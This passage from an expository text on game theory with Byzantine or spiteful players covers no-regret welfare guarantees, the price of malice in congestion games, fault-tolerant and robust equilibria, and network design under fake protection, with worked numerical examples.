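Blum and colleagues also give a guarantee for a class called "valid" games. In these games,

- an extra activity adds less to total welfare the more is already going on;
- each player earns at least what her presence adds to total welfare;
- the players' earnings add up to no more than total welfare.

In one example, internet companies choose which towns to serve, and the companies in a town split its value equally. Total welfare is the combined value of the towns with service.

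If k players have no regret and extra activity never lowers welfare, average welfare is at least half the most those k players could have produced on their own, however many Byzantine players join them.

The proof adds the k players' best plan to everything that happened on a given day. The combined total is at least OPT, since extra activity never lowers welfare. Because of diminishing returns, the plan adds no more than the sum of what each player's part would have added separately. Each of these amounts is at most what the player would have earned by switching to her part. On average over the days, a player without regret already earns at least that much. If W is average welfare, the k players' earnings add up to at most W, so

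OPT ≤ W + W.

But welfare W includes what the Byzantine players produce. Suppose Carl and Dan each serve a town worth 10, and Ruth sends nine companies into each town. Carl's and Dan's incomes each fall from 10 to 1, and neither would gain by moving, since a share of the other town would be worth only 10/11. Welfare is still 20, so the guarantee holds despite their losses. Only the location game's guarantee protects each player's own payoff.

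The condition that extra activity never lowers welfare also rules out much of what a spiteful player might do. Ruth's inspections, for example, destroy payoffs. Blum and colleagues note that in some games Byzantine players can make both welfare and the no-regret players' payoffs arbitrarily bad. If Ruth can press a button that lowers Carl's payoff by any amount she likes, whatever he does, then he can lose everything without regretting any choice.

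### Drivers who have no regret

In congestion games, malicious drivers add delay instead of taking customers. Roth (2008), in *The Price of Malice in Linear Congestion Games*, studies the case in which delays rise linearly with traffic. Gairing's argument for equilibrium, described earlier, applies almost unchanged here to give a guarantee for no-regret drivers.

His proof starts from the fact that a selfish driver in equilibrium can't gain by switching to her route in the best outcome. For a driver without regret, this is true on average over the days. If there are b Byzantine drivers and each can use a road only once per journey, they add at most b to its traffic. The same algebra then shows that the other drivers' average total delay is at most

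b + (3 + √(5 + 4b))/2

times the lowest total they could reach without the Byzantine drivers. This is Gairing's upper bound with b in place of Δ. The Byzantine drivers can coordinate, change their plans every day or commit to a threat. The others don't have to find an equilibrium, which may not exist in pure strategies.

Without Byzantine drivers, Blum and colleagues prove a factor of 5/2 for no-regret play, the same as for the worst Nash equilibrium. The two factors can differ when outcomes are measured differently. If n identical machines share a set of jobs and only the load on the busiest machine counts, the worst equilibrium exceeds the optimum by a factor that grows like log n/log log n, while the factor for no-regret play grows at least like √n.

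A planner who routes all the ordinary traffic doesn't need to learn anything. Chakrabarty and colleagues show that, on parallel roads with straight-line delays, her game against the malicious traffic has the same value whichever side moves first. She can therefore guarantee their bound of 1 + α/2 on the increase in her average delay, where α is the malicious share of traffic, even if the malicious player sees her plan in advance.

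### Losing a good equilibrium

The no-regret guarantees limit how bad the worst case can be, but a group that starts in a good equilibrium can still become much worse off within that limit. In *The Price of Uncertainty*, Balcan, Blum and Mansour study players who take turns switching to their current best response while Byzantine players also change their actions.

Ten commuters share a bus that costs 100, so each pays 10. Nine of them each have a taxi they could take instead, at fares of 19, 21, 24, 28, 33, 39, 49, 66 and 99, and anyone who shares a taxi splits the fare. Nobody wants to leave the bus. Now Ruth, a spiteful player, gets into the cheapest taxi. Its owner can share it with her for 9.50, so he leaves the bus, and the other nine pay 11.11 each. Ruth then moves to the second taxi, which would cost its owner 10.50, and he leaves too. If she continues in this way and no one who has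 left gets another turn, only one commuter stays on the bus. The ten commuters then pay 478 in total instead of 100.

This depends on an unlucky order of moves, since the first commuter would go back to the bus if he got the chance. But Balcan and colleagues prove a stronger result for these games, in which players choose a set to belong to and split its cost. In a game with n players, a single Byzantine player can move the group from an equilibrium with nearly the lowest possible cost to one that costs on the order of n times as much, which is as bad as any equilibrium in these games can be.

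Byzantine players do less damage in some other games. They have very little effect when jobs choose among identical machines, but with two machines that suit different jobs, one Byzantine player can raise the cost from 1 to the order of n. In a class that includes congestion games with straight-line delays, the expected cost stays within a fixed multiple of the optimum if players move in random order and the Byzantine players have only a limited effect on the cost of any given outcome.

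### Rules that tolerate faulty players

A designer who can choose the rules may be able to limit the damage. Eliaz's "fault-tolerant" rules, for example, are meant to work even with a few Byzantine players.

Suppose five neighbours share a heating system, and each wants the temperature as close as possible to her own ideal. If the system uses the average of their requests, one neighbour, Ruth, can set any temperature she likes by asking for something extreme. If it uses the median, the middle request, and the other four honestly ask for 18, 19, 20 and 21 degrees, Ruth can bring about any temperature between 19 and 20 but nothing outside that range. Two liars among the five can't push the temperature outside the range of the honest requests, although three can. Asking for one's true ideal is also a best response whatever the others ask for, since any other request either leaves the median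 unchanged or moves it further from that ideal.

A rule can make honesty a best response without protecting honest players' payoffs. In a second-price auction, a selfish Carl can do no better than bid his value, whatever the spiteful Ruth does, but she can still raise the price he pays.

Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern (2006) ask for both kinds of protection, and for protection against conspiracies as well. Wong, Levy and colleagues, in *Regret-freedom isn't free*, set out their definitions:

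- An equilibrium is k-resilient if no group of up to k players can change strategies together so that all of them gain.
- It is t-immune if no set of up to t players can lower the others' payoffs, whatever they do.
- It is (k, t)-robust if it is t-immune and, whatever any t players do, no group of up to k others can gain by changing strategies.

The project game has no robust equilibrium even for k = t = 1. If both players join, Ruth can cut Carl's payoff from 4 to 0 by working alone instead. In the mixed equilibrium, she can cut it from 3 to 0.75. If both work alone, she can't hurt him, but if she joined for whatever reason, he would have done better to join too.

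Some games have robust equilibria. Abraham and colleagues found them in secret sharing, where players hold pieces of a secret and can reconstruct it by combining enough pieces. But Wong and colleagues point out that the payoffs there depend only on who learns the secret, not on how many messages the players send.

Wong and colleagues prove that if players lose even a little payoff for each message they send, and can't prove they sent it, no robust equilibrium exists in which anyone benefits from communicating. In such an equilibrium, some player would have to send the first message, and sending it would have to be a best response even if the receiver had crashed. But the message would then be wasted, and the sender would have done better not to send it. The researchers compare this to car insurance, which is a waste of money in hindsight for anyone whose car is never stolen.

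Weakening the requirement doesn't help much. If everyone knows which players are Byzantine but not what they will do, an equilibrium of this kind is possible only if the other players never send them messages. Often it is impossible even then, because a Byzantine player might reward a message by more than it costs. If everyone knows what the Byzantine players will do but not who they are, the equilibrium still fails when those players send nothing from the start.

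Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that players accept some regret. Suppose Carl needs a file worth 5 to him, and Ruth and Dan both have copies. Each request costs 1, he must make all his requests at once, and at most one of the two will ignore him. If he asks both, he is sure to earn 5 − 2 = 3. If he asks one, he earns 4 or loses 1. If he is cautious, he asks both, although he will always see afterwards that one request would have been enough. If he instead thinks that one of them ignores requests with probability p, and that it is equally likely to be either, asking one earns him 4 − 2.5p on average, so he asks only one if p is below 0.4. Both approaches lead to equilibria in communication games that have no robust equilibria.

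### Networks built around fake protection

In the game with fake protection that Janus and colleagues study, the network's designer is also cautious and assumes the fakes are wherever they do the most harm.

Suppose one of 12 computers has fake protection, and an attacker who knows which one it is infects a single computer. A connected group of x surviving computers is worth x². A star with one protected hub would be the cheapest network to defend, but if the hub's protection is fake, the attack destroys everything. Janus and colleagues instead use a "generalised star", in which several protected computers all connect to each other and each has the same number of unprotected ones attached. With a core of four, each core computer has two others attached, so if one core computer's protection is fake, the attack destroys three computers and leaves nine. If protection costs c per computer, the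 designer's best choices are as follows.

| Network | Worst-case survivors | Value minus protection | Best when c is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 in the core | 11 | 121 − 12c | below 3.5 |
| Core of 6 | 10 | 100 − 6c | 3.5 to 9.5 |
| Core of 4 | 9 | 81 − 4c | 9.5 to 11.25 |
| Two separate halves, no protection | 6 | 36 | above 11.25 |

Owners who decide for themselves may not protect the core. If c is 10, the designer would like a core of four. But a cautious owner in that core can't count on ending up in a group larger than nine. A group of nine is worth 9 to her, so she won't pay 10 for protection.

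The problem shrinks as the network grows. With 1,000 computers and c = 10, the designer can make a core of 50, each with 19 others attached. A core owner who buys protection can count on keeping at least her own group of 20, which is worth 20 to her and costs 10 to protect, so every honest core owner buys it. The attacker can destroy at most 20 computers through the fake one. The remaining network is worth 980² = 960,400, or 959,900 after the cost of protection. That is about 4% less than the 1,000,000 an undamaged network would be worth without protection costs. With 10,000 computers and groups of the same size, the gap is about 0.4%. Janus and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero as the network grows, for any fixed number of fakes and of computers the attacker infects. They also show that this holds if the owners know the fakes are scattered at random and maximise their average payoff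 instead of their worst one.

The result holds only if losing a few computers takes away a tiny fraction of a very large network's value. This is true if the value grows with the square of the network's size. If the value doubled with every extra computer, losing 20 would divide it by about a million, however large the network was. The designer also has to know how many fakes there are, and Janus and colleagues leave open what she should do if she doesn't.
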